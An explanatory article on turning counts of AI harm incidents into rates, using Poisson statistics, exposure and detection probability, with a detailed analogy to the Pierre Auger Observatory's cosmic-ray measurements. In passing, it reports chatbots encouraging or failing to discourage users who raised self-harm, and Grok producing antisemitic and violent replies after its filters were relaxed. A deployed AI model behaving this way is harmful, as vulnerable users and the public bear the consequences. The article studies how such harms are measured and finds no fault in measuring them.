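# Estimating how often deployed AI systems cause serious harm: exposure, rare-event counts and the example of the Pierre Auger Observatory

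## Counts, exposure and rates

The harm rate of an AI system is the number of harmful events it causes per unit of use, such as injury crashes per million miles for a self-driving car or dangerous replies per million conversations for a chatbot. For most AI systems in public use, nobody has published such a rate, and the public has only counts. Other fields have long faced the problem of turning a small count into a rate. In cosmic-ray physics, the Pierre Auger Observatory in Argentina has worked on it for two decades.

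The counts of reported AI harm have risen for several years. The AI Incident Database, a public collection compiled mostly from news coverage, holds 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Until 2022, the yearly figure had stayed under 100. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a more automated collection, whose monthly count reached 435 incidents in January 2026. The growth seems to be continuing. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, listed 108 new entries in the AI Incident Database for the three months to January 2026 and 148 for May to July, though editors often add an entry well after the event.

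Many more people now use AI systems and many more journalists write about them, so the rise in the incident count alone cannot show whether the systems have become more harmful. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports Atherton's view that part of the rise reflects closer media scrutiny. The OECD notes on the web page of its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

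### The equation

Separating those explanations takes a few terms. An event is one countable occurrence of the thing under study, such as an injury crash or a harmful reply. Exposure (E) is the total opportunity for events to occur and for someone to see them, in units such as miles driven or conversations held. The rate (λ) is the expected number of events per unit of exposure. Detection probability (ε) is the chance that an event, once it has occurred, ends up in the record. Background (b) is the expected number of recorded events that the system did not cause. Together they give μ, the number of recorded events to expect:

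μ = λ · E · ε + b

A hypothetical chatbot gives medical advice in 2 million conversations a year. It causes 5 serious injuries per million conversations, and 40% of those injuries reach an incident database. Each year the database also gains one entry that wrongly blames the chatbot for an injury. The expected number of entries per year is therefore 5 × 2 × 0.4 + 1 = 5. At least four different changes could each raise it to 9: the injury rate doubles, the number of conversations doubles, the share of injuries reported doubles, or the number of false entries rises from one to five a year.

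| What changed | λ (per million) | E (millions) | ε | b | μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first year) | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 5 |
| The chatbot became twice as harmful | 10 | 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 9 |
| People used it twice as much | 5 | 4 | 0.4 | 1 | 9 |
| Journalists found twice as many of the injuries | 5 | 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 9 |
| More entries blamed it wrongly | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 5 | 9 |

In practice these changes can overlap, since doubling use would also increase the number of coincidental injuries among users. But the database looks the same after any of the four changes, and only the first should make a safety engineer worry about the chatbot itself.

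Solving the equation for the rate gives the estimate λ = (n − b) / (E · ε), where n is the number of recorded events. The estimate is divided by both exposure and detection probability, so an analyst who believes that ε is 0.4 when it is really 0.8 will report double the true rate. Background is subtracted from the count, so its relative effect is largest when counts are small. In the example, 5 recorded events give an estimate of 5 injuries per million conversations if the background is 1, but 1.25 if it is 4.

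The rate of harm can fall while the number of harmful events rises, if exposure grows faster. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that US users sought support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. It estimates that the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Exposure roughly tripled while these failures grew by a factor of about 1.7, so the rate fell from roughly 60 per 100 conversations to 33.

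The fall in the rate is more believable than its level. Mengesha and colleagues multiplied their exposure figure by the share of undesired replies that OpenAI had published for ChatGPT, and they applied the same share to every other company's chatbot. They had no independent count of bad conversations, so the falling rate restates OpenAI's own reported improvement. OpenAI had also measured the share on "challenging" conversations, which probably makes 60 per 100 too high for ordinary ones. After allowing for rough errors in each input, the researchers assigned 59% to use having grown while harm per use fell, 10% to both having risen, and most of the rest to no clear answer.

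### The Poisson distribution

There is a fifth way for a database to go from 5 entries to 9, which is luck. Even if no term in the equation changes, the recorded number will differ from year to year. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count n when the expected count is μ:

P(n) = μⁿ · e^(−μ) / n!

Here e is about 2.718, and n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. The formula comes from cutting the exposure into many small pieces, in this case conversations. When the chance of an event in each piece is tiny and the pieces do not affect one another, the total count follows the Poisson formula almost exactly. Without the background, each of the 2 million conversations has a 2-in-a-million chance of producing a recorded injury (5 in a million, times 0.4), so the expected count is 4. Adding an independent Poisson background with mean 1 gives another Poisson count, with μ = 5.

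The distribution's mean and its variance, the usual measure of spread, are both μ. The standard deviation, or typical distance from the mean, is the square root of μ, which is about 2.2 for the chatbot. The count will be between 3 and 7 in roughly three years out of four, and it will reach 9 or more about 7% of the time even if nothing has changed. As counts grow, the standard deviation shrinks relative to the mean, from 45% at 5 events to 10% at 100. The jump from 233 to 362 in the AI Incident Database is about five times the typical chance difference between two such counts, so chance alone is a poor explanation for it.

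All this rests on three assumptions, and AI systems strain each of them.

The Poisson formula assumes that events are independent. A software update can break this assumption because it reaches every user on the same day, so one change can cause many harmful events. Stanford HAI recounts that in July 2025 xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, relaxed Grok's safety filters, and within hours users were sharing screenshots of antisemitic and violent replies. If harms arrive in clusters of ten, an expected count of 100 has a standard deviation of about 32, rather than the 10 given by the Poisson formula, so an analyst who ignores the clustering will greatly underestimate the uncertainty.

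The rate must also stay constant for a single figure to describe the whole period. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT's default model gave undesired replies in about 60% of the relevant conversations until July 2025 and about 8% from October. The Poisson formula can still hold when the rate changes, as long as the events remain independent, but a single figure for 2025 would average over several products, the worst of which OpenAI has since replaced.

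Finally, estimating a rate requires knowing the exposure. The Poisson distribution describes only random variation in the count. If the true number of conversations is twice the assumed number, the estimated rate will be twice the true rate, and collecting more events will not correct the error.

### What counts as serious harm

The equation can't be used until someone has defined an event. The two definitions of a serious AI incident that matter most in policy are similar. One is in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, and appears on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The other is the OECD's, which Perset and Aranda (2024) drafted to align with the Act and set out in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*. Both cover four kinds of harm that an AI system leads to "directly or indirectly": death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical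 infrastructure; breaches of rights; and serious harm to property or the environment.

These small differences in wording would change a count considerably. The OECD counts only serious violations of rights, but it includes labour and intellectual property rights. The AI Act's clause on rights omits the word "serious", so read literally it would cover any infringement of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) narrows this to infringements that significantly interfere with protected rights on a large scale. The OECD also includes harm from any misuse, intended or not, whereas the Commission would exclude harm from uses that the provider could not reasonably foresee. The OECD lets a series of small incidents add up to one serious incident, which is sensible policy but makes incidents harder to count.

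Neither definition sets a threshold for when harm to health becomes serious, and Perset and Aranda leave the judgement to each jurisdiction. The Commission's draft guidance is more usable because it lists what serious harm to health can include: life-threatening illness or injury, temporary or permanent impairment of the body, a hospital stay, medical treatment to prevent such outcomes, and psychological illness that stops a person from functioning day to day. The guidance also counts an AI system's failure as a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. A misread scan that leads a doctor to the wrong treatment meets this test. The Commission wrote the list for the legal category of high-risk systems, but it works just as well for other systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the EU has since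 postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

Below, serious harm means a death, or harm to a person's health of a kind on the Commission's list. The OECD and EU definitions are almost identical on this part, and deaths and hospital stays are recorded whether or not anyone is interested in AI. A harmful chatbot reply is not itself a serious harm under this definition, but the OECD calls it a hazard if it could plausibly lead to one. The rate of harmful replies is often the only rate researchers can measure, but it differs from the rate of injuries that may follow.

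In the self-harm case, the total depends heavily on what is counted. Mengesha and colleagues also searched the OECD's monitor for US incidents of this kind in 2025 and, after removing duplicates and general trend stories, found four harms to individual people. They estimated that a chatbot responded badly in 4 million conversations. Some of that millionfold gap comes from injuries that never made the news, but much of it comes from comparing a count of injured people with a count of bad conversations. Smaller changes of definition also matter. When they wrote, more than a third of the monitor's 14,530 entries were hazards, so switching off the filter that excludes hazards raises the total by more than half.

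Analysts have to define the event before they count cases. Someone who reads the cases first can fit the definition to them, perhaps without noticing, and a definition that loosens halfway through a study will make the event seem more frequent even if the true rate hasn't changed. Mengesha and colleagues suggest writing the question in a fixed form: among these subjects, with this opportunity for harm, how many of these events occur per period? To fill it in, the analyst has to choose the event and the matching exposure together.

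### The denominator problem

After choosing an exposure, an analyst still has to find a number for it. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that this is the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. The denominator is the exposure that an analyst divides a count by to get a rate. Without one, Santoro points out, a doubling of reported harms could equally reflect worse systems, better reporting, better detection or twice the deployment, each of which would call for a different policy.

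Santoro makes an exception for self-driving cars. Crashes are easy to recognise, US regulators require companies to report them, and the cars record the miles they drive. A regulator can therefore compare crashes per million miles across companies, places and years.

Medicine is Santoro's hardest case, even though hospitals already track adverse events. An analyst could divide the number of harms by the number of AI model outputs, clinical decisions in which a clinician responded to an AI recommendation, or patient encounters in which an AI system was active. Suppose a hospital records 10 serious harms in a year with 5 million model outputs, 200,000 AI-assisted decisions and 40,000 encounters. The same 10 harms give a rate of 2 per million outputs, 50 per million decisions or 250 per million encounters. Santoro thinks dividing by AI-assisted decisions ties the rate most closely to the moment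 when AI shapes care. But most electronic health records do not flag those decisions, so hospitals cannot count them today.

Better logging could close that gap, as Santoro says, which is a reason to doubt that exposure is the deepest difficulty. A chatbot company can count its conversations, and a hospital could count its AI-assisted decisions if its software marked them. These numbers are missing mostly because nobody has logged them or their owners have not published them. Deepfakes are harder to count, since no single organisation sees all of them. Santoro adds that even a clean rate per decision would not show that AI caused the harms without a comparison with unassisted care. The harm that occurs without AI is the background term, and it can be very hard to estimate when that harm is common, as suicide is, but a comparison group at least offers a way to start.

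Detection probability is the hardest term to know for AI systems, because measuring it requires finding out about harms that were never recorded. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry: someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, record it and pass the record on, and the database must then pick up the report and judge it to be in scope. If each filter let through half of the cases that reached it, about one harm in 64 would enter the database, compared with about one in four if each let through 80%. For most AI systems, nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth, and the estimated rate of harm differs between them by a factor of about 17.

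## How the Pierre Auger Observatory measures the arrival rate of rare particles

Physicists at the Pierre Auger Observatory use the same equation under much better conditions. More than 97% of the showers they set out to count trigger their detector, and their background is close to zero. They count ultra-high-energy cosmic rays, which are atomic nuclei from space, most of them probably from outside our galaxy. A few of these nuclei carry more than 100 EeV. One EeV is 10¹⁸ electronvolts, and 100 EeV is about 16 joules, roughly the energy of a tennis ball moving at 85 km/h.

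### Air showers and the array

The nucleus strikes the air high in the atmosphere and never reaches the ground. The collision creates new particles, which strike more air in turn and build up a cascade called an air shower. According to Stadelmaier (2025), *Reconstructing Air-Shower Observables using a Universality-Based Model at the Pierre Auger Observatory*, a shower contains about a billion particles per EeV, spread over as much as several kilometres. Because of this spread, detectors placed far apart can sample the same shower, which makes the measurement affordable.

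The observatory has about 1,600 water tanks, 1.5 km apart on a triangular grid that covers 3,000 km² of Argentine plain. Each tank has a surface of 10 m², so the tanks cover about five millionths of the ground. Sensors in each tank record the flashes of light that fast particles give off as they cross the water. The observatory's paper *The energy spectrum of UHECRs across 3/4 of the sky* shows a 72 EeV shower that reached 18 tanks and a nearly horizontal 93 EeV shower that reached 75. Twenty-four telescopes around the edge of the grid observe the air above the tanks.

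Most of what a tank registers is background. *Trigger and Aperture of the Surface Detector Array* (Abraham, Abreu and colleagues, 2011) reports that stray muons, particles like electrons but heavier, cross each tank about 3,000 times a second. The radio link can carry less than one full event per tank per hour. Electronics in the tank therefore pass on only strong or drawn-out signals, about 20 a second, and a central computer looks for groups of nearby tanks whose signals match in time. Physicists then check that the times fit a flat front of particles moving at the speed of light. Fewer than one chance coincidence a day passes the main version of this test, compared with about one real shower a minute. In the equation, b is therefore less than 0.1% of n.

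### One per square kilometre per century?

Popular accounts often say that particles above 100 EeV arrive at a rate of one per square kilometre per century. The collaboration's own data make them about fifteen times rarer. In *The Energy Spectrum of Ultra-High Energy Cosmic Rays across Declinations* (2025), the Pierre Auger Collaboration lists 24 events above 100 EeV, or about 23 after a correction for measurement error, from an exposure of 104,900 km² sr yr. This unit multiplies the area of ground by the amount of sky in view, in steradians (sr), and by the years of observation. A flat square kilometre with open sky above it has a collecting power of π km² sr, so the rate at the ground is

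23 ÷ 104,900 × π ≈ 0.0007 per km² per year,

or one per square kilometre roughly every 1,500 years. Errors in the energy measurement could double this rate, which would still leave about seven centuries between arrivals. The popular figure would be right for particles above about 55 EeV.

About two particles above 100 EeV land on the observatory's 3,000 km² each year. The ground closest to any one tank covers about 2 km², so such a particle lands there about once in 750 years. A single tank also could not measure the particle's energy.

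### Deriving the exposure

Abraham and colleagues calculate the exposure by adding up the smallest useful units of the array, each a tank with six working neighbours. They keep a shower only if all six nearest neighbours of the tank with the strongest signal are working. This rule discards good data at the edge of the array and around broken tanks, and reduces the collecting area by about 10%. But it also removes showers with badly measured energies, such as one that landed at the border and triggered only four tanks. The tank data gave that shower an energy of 14 EeV, while a telescope measured 3 EeV. Without the rule, the collecting area would also grow with energy, because powerful showers that land outside the array can still trigger it.

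The strongest signal normally comes from the tank nearest the centre of the shower. Each tank with six working neighbours therefore accounts for the ground that lies closer to it than to any other tank. On a triangular grid, that ground is a hexagon with an area of

(√3 / 2) × (1.5 km)² ≈ 1.95 km².

A slanting shower meets a smaller target, in the same way that a tilted coin looks thinner. At an angle θ from the vertical, the apparent area of the hexagon shrinks by a factor of cos θ, and the thin ring of sky at that angle contains 2π sin θ dθ steradians. Adding up the rings from 0° to 60° gives

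1.95 km² × ∫ cos θ · 2π sin θ dθ = 1.95 km² × π sin² 60° ≈ 4.59 km² sr.

The last step is to multiply by the number of working hexagons, N(t), and sum over time:

E = 4.59 km² sr × ∫ N(t) dt

For this calculation the collaboration records N(t) every second, while its neutrino search uses a count for every minute. A thousand hexagons working for a full year provide 4,590 km² sr yr. The total for 2004 to 2022 is 81,100 km² sr yr, equivalent to about 930 hexagons running continuously for 19 years. That is well below the array's 1,600 tanks because construction continued until mid-2008, tanks at the edge never count as hexagons, and some tanks are always out of order.

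Inclined showers, which arrive between 60° and 80° from the vertical, provide a check on the formula. The collaboration analyses them separately because the Earth's magnetic field distorts them. Their factor is π (sin² 80° − sin² 60°), which is 29% of the factor for steeper showers. Their published exposure is 23,800 km² sr yr, also 29% of the 81,100 km² sr yr for steeper showers.

Running time is harder to establish than area, because a fault in the central software can stop the recording while every tank appears to be working. Abraham and colleagues used the Poisson distribution to find such gaps. If showers arrive independently at a constant average rate, the chance of a gap longer than T is e^(−T/τ), where τ is the average gap. In 2008 the average gap was 72 seconds, so a gap of 14 minutes or more should follow fewer than one event in 100,000. They treated any gap that improbable as dead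 time. Between 2004 and 2008, this dead time cut the effective running time from 96% to 87%. Most of it fell in the first two years, when the array was small, so the exposure dropped by only 3%. The remaining uncertainty in the total exposure is below 3%.

When the collaboration excludes an unstable period, it removes both the events and the exposure from that period (Ravignani, 2025, *Measurement of the cosmic-ray flux from 2.5 EeV*). Removing only one would bias the rate. For the same reason, an exposure is valid only for the selection rule used to calculate it. In *Probing for anisotropies at different angular scales*, Abdul Halim, Abreu and colleagues (2026) use a looser rule that accepts showers with only five working neighbours, and their exposure for the same 19 years is 123,000 km² sr yr. Dividing a count made under the strict rule by this exposure would give a rate about 15% too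 low. An AI company would make a similar mistake if it counted conversations in every country but harmful replies in only some of them.

### The 2025 spectrum

Once the exposure is known, the basic rate takes one division. The collaboration's 2025 totals are about 310,000 events and 104,900 ± 3,100 km² sr yr, so

310,000 ÷ 104,900 ≈ 3.0 per km² sr yr.

This figure is a fair illustration of the method, but it combines counts with two energy thresholds, so it isn't strictly the rate above either one. The collaboration counted showers within 60° of the vertical from 2.5 EeV upwards and inclined showers only from 4 EeV upwards. The separate rates are 279,131 ÷ 81,100 ≈ 3.44 per km² sr yr for the first group and 31,543 ÷ 23,800 ≈ 1.33 per km² sr yr for the second.

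The published spectrum gives a separate rate for each narrow band of energy, corrected for events placed in the wrong band. The random error in a shower's measured energy is about 15% near 4 EeV, according to Abdul Halim and colleagues. Low-energy particles far outnumber high-energy ones, so these errors move more events into a band from below than from above, and most bands end up with too many events. The collaboration corrects for this by multiplying the count in each band by an estimated factor, usually between 0.9 and 1. In the lowest band, this reduces the count from 107,232 events to about 98,200. Summed over all bands, the correction lowers the rate above 2.5 EeV from 3.44 to 3.23 per km² sr yr, which is about ten particles a year on each square kilometre of ground.

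### The full-efficiency threshold

Dividing the event count by the exposure doesn't account for showers the array misses, so the result is accurate only where the array detects nearly all of them. A weak shower may reach too few tanks to trigger the array. For inclined showers, the collaboration's fitted curve gives a detection probability of 50% at 1 EeV, about 89% at 2 EeV and 99% at 4 EeV.

To count weaker showers accurately by dividing by these percentages, physicists would need to know which type of nucleus started each shower, and nobody can identify it. At low energies, iron nuclei trigger the array slightly more often than protons do because they produce more muons. The collaboration therefore counts only showers above the energy at which more than 97% of them trigger the array, whichever nucleus started them.

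Abraham and colleagues found this threshold in three ways, all of which gave about 3 EeV. They randomly varied the signals from recorded showers and checked how often the altered showers would still have triggered the array. They also counted how many of the showers detected by the telescopes had triggered the array. Finally, they simulated about 13,000 showers from protons, iron nuclei and photons. In *Measurement of the cosmic-ray energy spectrum above 2.5×10¹⁸ eV* (2020), the collaboration set the threshold for steep showers at 2.5 EeV.

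The comparison with the telescopes is probably the most convincing of the three, because it starts with showers that a different instrument detected. It isn't fully independent of the array, since at least one tank also had to respond. The first method starts with showers that the array itself detected, so it could leave out the kind that the array misses, although this matters little near full efficiency. The observatory can test individual tanks in a similar way. At seven places in the array, three tanks stand 11 metres apart, and Abraham and colleagues used about 10,000 events to measure how often one tank triggered when its neighbour did.

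For most AI harms, nobody has shown that nearly every case above some level of severity reaches a database. If such a level existed, an analyst could count only the cases above it, without having to account for unreported minor ones.

### Calibrating the energy

A threshold is only useful if the energy estimates are accurate, and the tanks can't measure energy directly. A shower loses about 70 to 80% of its energy in the air, so an estimate based on the tanks alone would rely on theoretical models of how showers develop, and these models describe some collisions that particle accelerators haven't tested.

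The telescopes avoid most of this problem. Nitrogen in the air glows faintly as a shower passes, and the total light shows how much energy the shower deposited. The physicists add 12 to 14% for energy that muons and neutrinos carry into the ground. The telescopes work only on clear, moonless nights, about 15% of the time, whereas the tanks work almost continuously. The collaboration therefore uses showers that both instruments recorded to work out how to convert tank signals into energies, and applies that conversion to the showers that only the tanks recorded.

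The conversion starts with the signal strength 1,000 metres from the shower's centre. Slanting showers pass through more air and arrive weaker, so the physicists first rescale this signal to the value it would have had at 38° from the vertical. The result is the shower size S, in units of the signal from one muon passing straight down through a tank. From 4,703 showers that both instruments recorded, they found

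energy = 0.186 EeV × S^1.021.

A vertical shower of size 40 has an energy of about 8 EeV. The calibration for inclined showers uses only 605 events. The collaboration had to raise the inclined energies by about 3% near the threshold to make the vertical and inclined sets agree.

### Unequal coverage of the sky

The observatory lies at 35° south, so the southern sky is in view for much longer than the northern sky, and part of the northern sky never rises above the horizon. A raw map of arrival directions would therefore make the north look almost empty. Only 5,632 of the events above 4 EeV, about 4%, came from the northernmost band that the array can observe.

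The collaboration corrects for this by calculating a separate exposure for each band of sky. The northernmost band had an exposure of 4,100 km² sr yr, also about 4% of the total. Its rate is 5,632 ÷ 4,100 ≈ 1.37 per km² sr yr, the same as the average over all the sky the array observes. A similar correction is possible for AI systems that some groups use far more than others.

Above 8 EeV, the true arrival rate is about 6% higher than average on one side of the sky and 6% lower on the other. The collaboration compared five bands of sky and found no differences beyond what this variation and chance could explain. A single average is therefore a reasonable summary for cosmic rays, but the physicists had to check this before relying on it.

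### A steep spectrum and a 14% error

The arrival rate falls quickly with energy, and even faster at the top of the range. The figures below come from adding up the collaboration's corrected counts.

| Particles above | Events after correction | Rate (per km² sr yr) | Average time between arrivals on 1 km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 EeV | 293,000 | 3.2 | 5 weeks |
| 10 EeV | 27,850 | 0.27 | 14 months |
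| 25 EeV | 4,014 | 0.038 | 8 years |
| 50 EeV | 492 | 0.0047 | 70 years |
| 100 EeV | 23 | 0.0002 | 1,500 years |

The rate falls by a factor of 8 from 25 to 50 EeV, and by a factor of more than 20 from 50 to 100 EeV. Physicists describe the slope with a number γ, where the rate per unit of energy is proportional to E^(−γ) and E is the energy. The collaboration found γ ≈ 2.99 between 13 and 48 EeV and γ ≈ 5.3 above 48 EeV. Physicists have several possible explanations for this steepening but haven't settled on one.

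Because of the steepening, an estimate of the rarest events based on the more common ones would be far too high. The array recorded 24 particles above 100 EeV, but it would have recorded about 300 if the slope between 13 and 48 EeV had continued.

Finding smaller bends in the spectrum took a lot of exposure. In 2020, with an exposure of 60,400 km² sr yr, the collaboration had moderately strong evidence that the spectrum also steepens near 13 EeV. With 104,900 km² sr yr, the evidence is very strong. When the physicists simulated 100 million datasets without this bend, only two showed as strong a sign of one as the real data.

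A steep spectrum also magnifies errors in energy. The telescopes' energy scale could be wrong by about 14%, which would shift all the energies together. If every energy is 14% too high, many particles below a threshold appear to be above it. The number of particles above a given energy is proportional to E^(−(γ−1)), so the measured rate is too high by a factor of 1.14^(γ−1). This factor is 1.34 near the bottom of the range, where γ = 3.26, and about 1.76 above 48 EeV.

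The published uncertainties agree with this estimate. Ravignani gives the rate near 3 EeV as 1.269, with a statistical uncertainty of 0.003 and a systematic uncertainty, mostly from the energy scale, of 0.40. The systematic uncertainty is 32% of the rate and more than a hundred times the statistical uncertainty. Recording more showers would reduce only the statistical uncertainty. Counts of AI harm could have the same weakness. If minor injuries greatly outnumber serious ones, slightly loosening the definition of "serious" will raise the count disproportionately.

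### Limits from searches that found nothing

The array recorded no particles at all between 158 and 200 EeV, but the data still say something about their rate. By the Poisson formula, an expected count of 2.3 gives a 10% chance of recording none. At 90% confidence, the expected count is therefore below 2.3, and dividing by the exposure gives

2.3 ÷ 104,900 ≈ 0.00002 per km² sr yr.

This is an upper limit, the highest rate still compatible with the data at the stated confidence level. It corresponds to less than one arrival per square kilometre in about 14,000 years.

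The observatory's search for neutrinos uses the same reasoning. Neutrinos are particles that usually pass through the atmosphere, and the Earth too, without hitting anything. When one does interact, it can do so deep in the atmosphere and start a shower close to the ground. An ordinary cosmic ray arriving at the same slant starts its shower much higher up, and mostly muons survive to reach the tanks, so the two kinds of shower leave signals of different shapes.

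Sehgal (2025), in *Search for Ultra-High-Energy Neutrinos at the Pierre Auger Observatory*, reports a search through data from 2014 to 2021 for neutrinos arriving between 60° and 75° from the vertical. The researchers first used a random 20% of the data to decide how neutrino-like a shower had to be to count. They chose a threshold that ordinary showers should pass less than once in 20 years, then searched the data and found no showers that passed it.

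After allowing for systematic errors, the researchers found that the largest expected number of neutrinos compatible with their observations was 2.39. To convert this into a limit on the rate, they needed the array's exposure to neutrinos. They started with the same 1.95 km² hexagons and the log of how many were working, which gave the equivalent of about 6.75 years of the full array running. They then multiplied this by the chance that a neutrino interacts in the air and the chance that the resulting shower is identified in the array's data.

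The array has not recorded a neutrino at these energies, so both chances come from theory and simulation. The uncertainty in the exposure is −13% to +19.5%, compared with 3% for ordinary cosmic rays. The final limit also depends on an assumption about how the number of neutrinos falls with energy. Two triggers that the observatory added in 2013 respond better to weak neutrino showers, and including them tightened the limit by about 25% for the same observing period.

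A smaller search shows how much exposure matters. In *Search for a diffuse flux of photons*, Abdul Halim, Abreu and colleagues (2025) looked for photons with energies of 0.05 to 0.2 EeV, whose showers contain few muons. They used 15 months of data from 19 tanks on just 2 km², along with underground muon detectors. Their upper limits are 13.3 to 13.8 photons per km² sr yr, and they expect ten more years of data to lower these limits by a factor of about 20. When a search like this does find candidates, some may be real, so the largest number of photons compatible with the data is higher. Researchers still divide that number by the exposure to get the upper limit.

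A count of zero is informative because the physicists know the exposure without relying on the events. The area comes from the spacing of the grid, the running time mainly from the tanks' status messages, and the efficiency from twin tanks, telescopes and simulations. The search for hidden gaps uses the arrival times of showers, but it changed the exposure by only 3%. If shower reports were the only sign that a tank was working, the physicists could not tell a quiet tank from a broken one. The same doubt applies to an AI product with no entries in an incident database.

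## Calculating a rate from few events, and how much exposure is enough

A company that finds 3 serious injuries in 50 million chatbot conversations can estimate the rate as n / E, which is 0.6 injuries per 10 million conversations. This assumes for now that the company detects every injury and that the background is zero. Even then, the estimate is uncertain because the count varies by chance. The company would find 3 or more injuries 8% of the time if the expected count were 1, and 3 or fewer 8% of the time if it were 7. So two systems whose rates differ by a factor of seven could plausibly both produce 3 injuries.

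### The exact interval

Statisticians describe this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range of expected counts that are compatible with the observed one. Garwood's *Fiducial Limits for the Poisson Distribution* gave the exact interval for Poisson counts in 1936. For n observed events, the lower end of a 95% interval is the expected count at which n or more events would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the expected count at which n or fewer would occur that rarely. For 3 events, the interval runs from 0.62 to 8.77.

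An analyst could find both ends by trial and error, but the chi-squared distribution, which any statistics package includes, gives them directly:

lower = ½ χ²(0.025; 2n)

upper = ½ χ²(0.975; 2n + 2)

Here χ²(p; d) is the value that a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom stays below with probability p. When n is 0, the lower end is 0. The formula works because the company finds 3 or fewer injuries exactly when the fourth injury falls outside its 50 million conversations, and the exposure needed to reach the fourth injury follows a scaled chi-squared distribution.

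Dividing both ends by the exposure E gives an interval for the rate, here 0.12 to 1.75 injuries per 10 million conversations. If the company detects only a fraction ε of the injuries, it has to divide by E · ε instead.

| Events recorded | Exact 95% interval for the expected count | Interval relative to the estimate | 95% upper limit on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.69 | – | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.57 | −97% to +457% | 4.74 |
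| 3 | 0.62 to 8.77 | −79% to +192% | 7.75 |
| 10 | 4.80 to 18.39 | −52% to +84% | 16.96 |
| 100 | 81.4 to 121.6 | −19% to +22% | 118.1 |

The limits for up to 10 events match the tables in *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable*, and those for 100 come from the formula. The last column is for analysts who only want to show that a rate isn't too high. A two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, but an analyst who needs only the upper end can allow the full 5% there, which gives a slightly lower limit. Analysts should choose between a two-sided interval and a single upper limit before seeing the count.

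The exact interval is conservative. Counts are whole numbers, so the chance of error can't be set at exactly 5%, and Garwood noted that it is often considerably smaller. For example, the upper limit in the last column is never below 3.00, so it can't be too low if the true expected count is 2. But the interval covers only random variation in independent events, so it is too narrow when harms come in clusters and leaves out errors in the exposure or the detection probability.

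### Zero events and the rule of three

When no events occur, the Poisson formula reduces to P(0) = e^(−μ). The upper limit is the expected count at which an empty record has a probability of 5%:

e^(−μ) = 0.05, so μ = −ln 0.05 = 2.996 ≈ 3.

With 95% confidence, the rate is therefore below 3 / E, a result known as the rule of three. The Pierre Auger Observatory's figure of 2.3 comes from the same calculation at 90% confidence.

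Medical researchers often use the rule. If none of 1,500 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, its true frequency is probably below 1 in 500. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance recommends the rule for side effects discovered only after the trials, and advises against calculating their frequency from voluntary reports. Using the rule this way can make a side effect look more common than it is, because the rule gives an upper limit, not an estimate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. An AI company that announces zero incidents should have to answer the same questions.

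The rule also applies to tests before release. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts that ask a model for harmful replies. If a model gives no harmful replies, its rate on prompts like these is probably below about 1 in 170. That bound is useful for common failures but not for rare ones. If an evaluator wants to know whether the rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, seeing no harmful replies is only weak evidence for the lower rate, because that result is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. By Kaur's formula, it would take about 4,600 prompts with no harmful replies to shift the odds tenfold toward the lower rate.

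When failures are more common, a test that finds one harmful reply can still be evidence for a lower rate. If the rate is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 200, one harmful reply in 520 prompts favours 1 in 200, since a rate of 1 in 100 would produce about five on average. These inferences apply only to the kind of prompts tested. Kaur also requires the test prompts to represent real use, which prompts written to provoke harm usually don't.

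Upper limits are also a poor way to compare models. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes safety evaluations in which 2,000 runs per model typically produce no failures. The original model and a version with further training then have the same upper limit, about 1 failure in 670 runs, so the evaluator can't tell whether the extra training made failures rarer.

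### The Jeffreys prior

With zero events, n / E gives a rate of zero, which is not a credible estimate. A Bayesian estimate avoids this by starting with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rates, and updating it with the count. The Jeffreys prior is a common choice for analysts who don't want to build in an opinion. For a Poisson rate λ, its density is proportional to 1/√λ, and it gives the same answer whether the analyst works with the rate or, for example, its logarithm.

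After n events, the average estimate of the rate is (n + ½) / E. The 95% interval for the expected count runs from ½ χ²(0.025; 2n + 1) to ½ χ²(0.975; 2n + 1), with degrees of freedom halfway between the two values in the exact formula. For 3 events the interval is 0.84 to 8.01, a little narrower than the exact one. For 100 events it is 81.8 to 121.1, and the difference is negligible.

The choice of method matters most at zero events, where the one-sided 95% limit is 1.92 with the Jeffreys prior and 3.00 with the exact method. The difference comes from the prior, since a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, also gives 3.00. If the true expected count were 2, there would be no events about 14% of the time, and the Jeffreys limit would then be too low. The exact limit is better for a safety claim, while (n + ½) / E is a reasonable single estimate of the rate.

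### Planning a study

The same formulas can show how much exposure a study needs. To show with 95% confidence that a rate lies below some level λ₀, an analyst who sees no events needs

E = 3 / λ₀.

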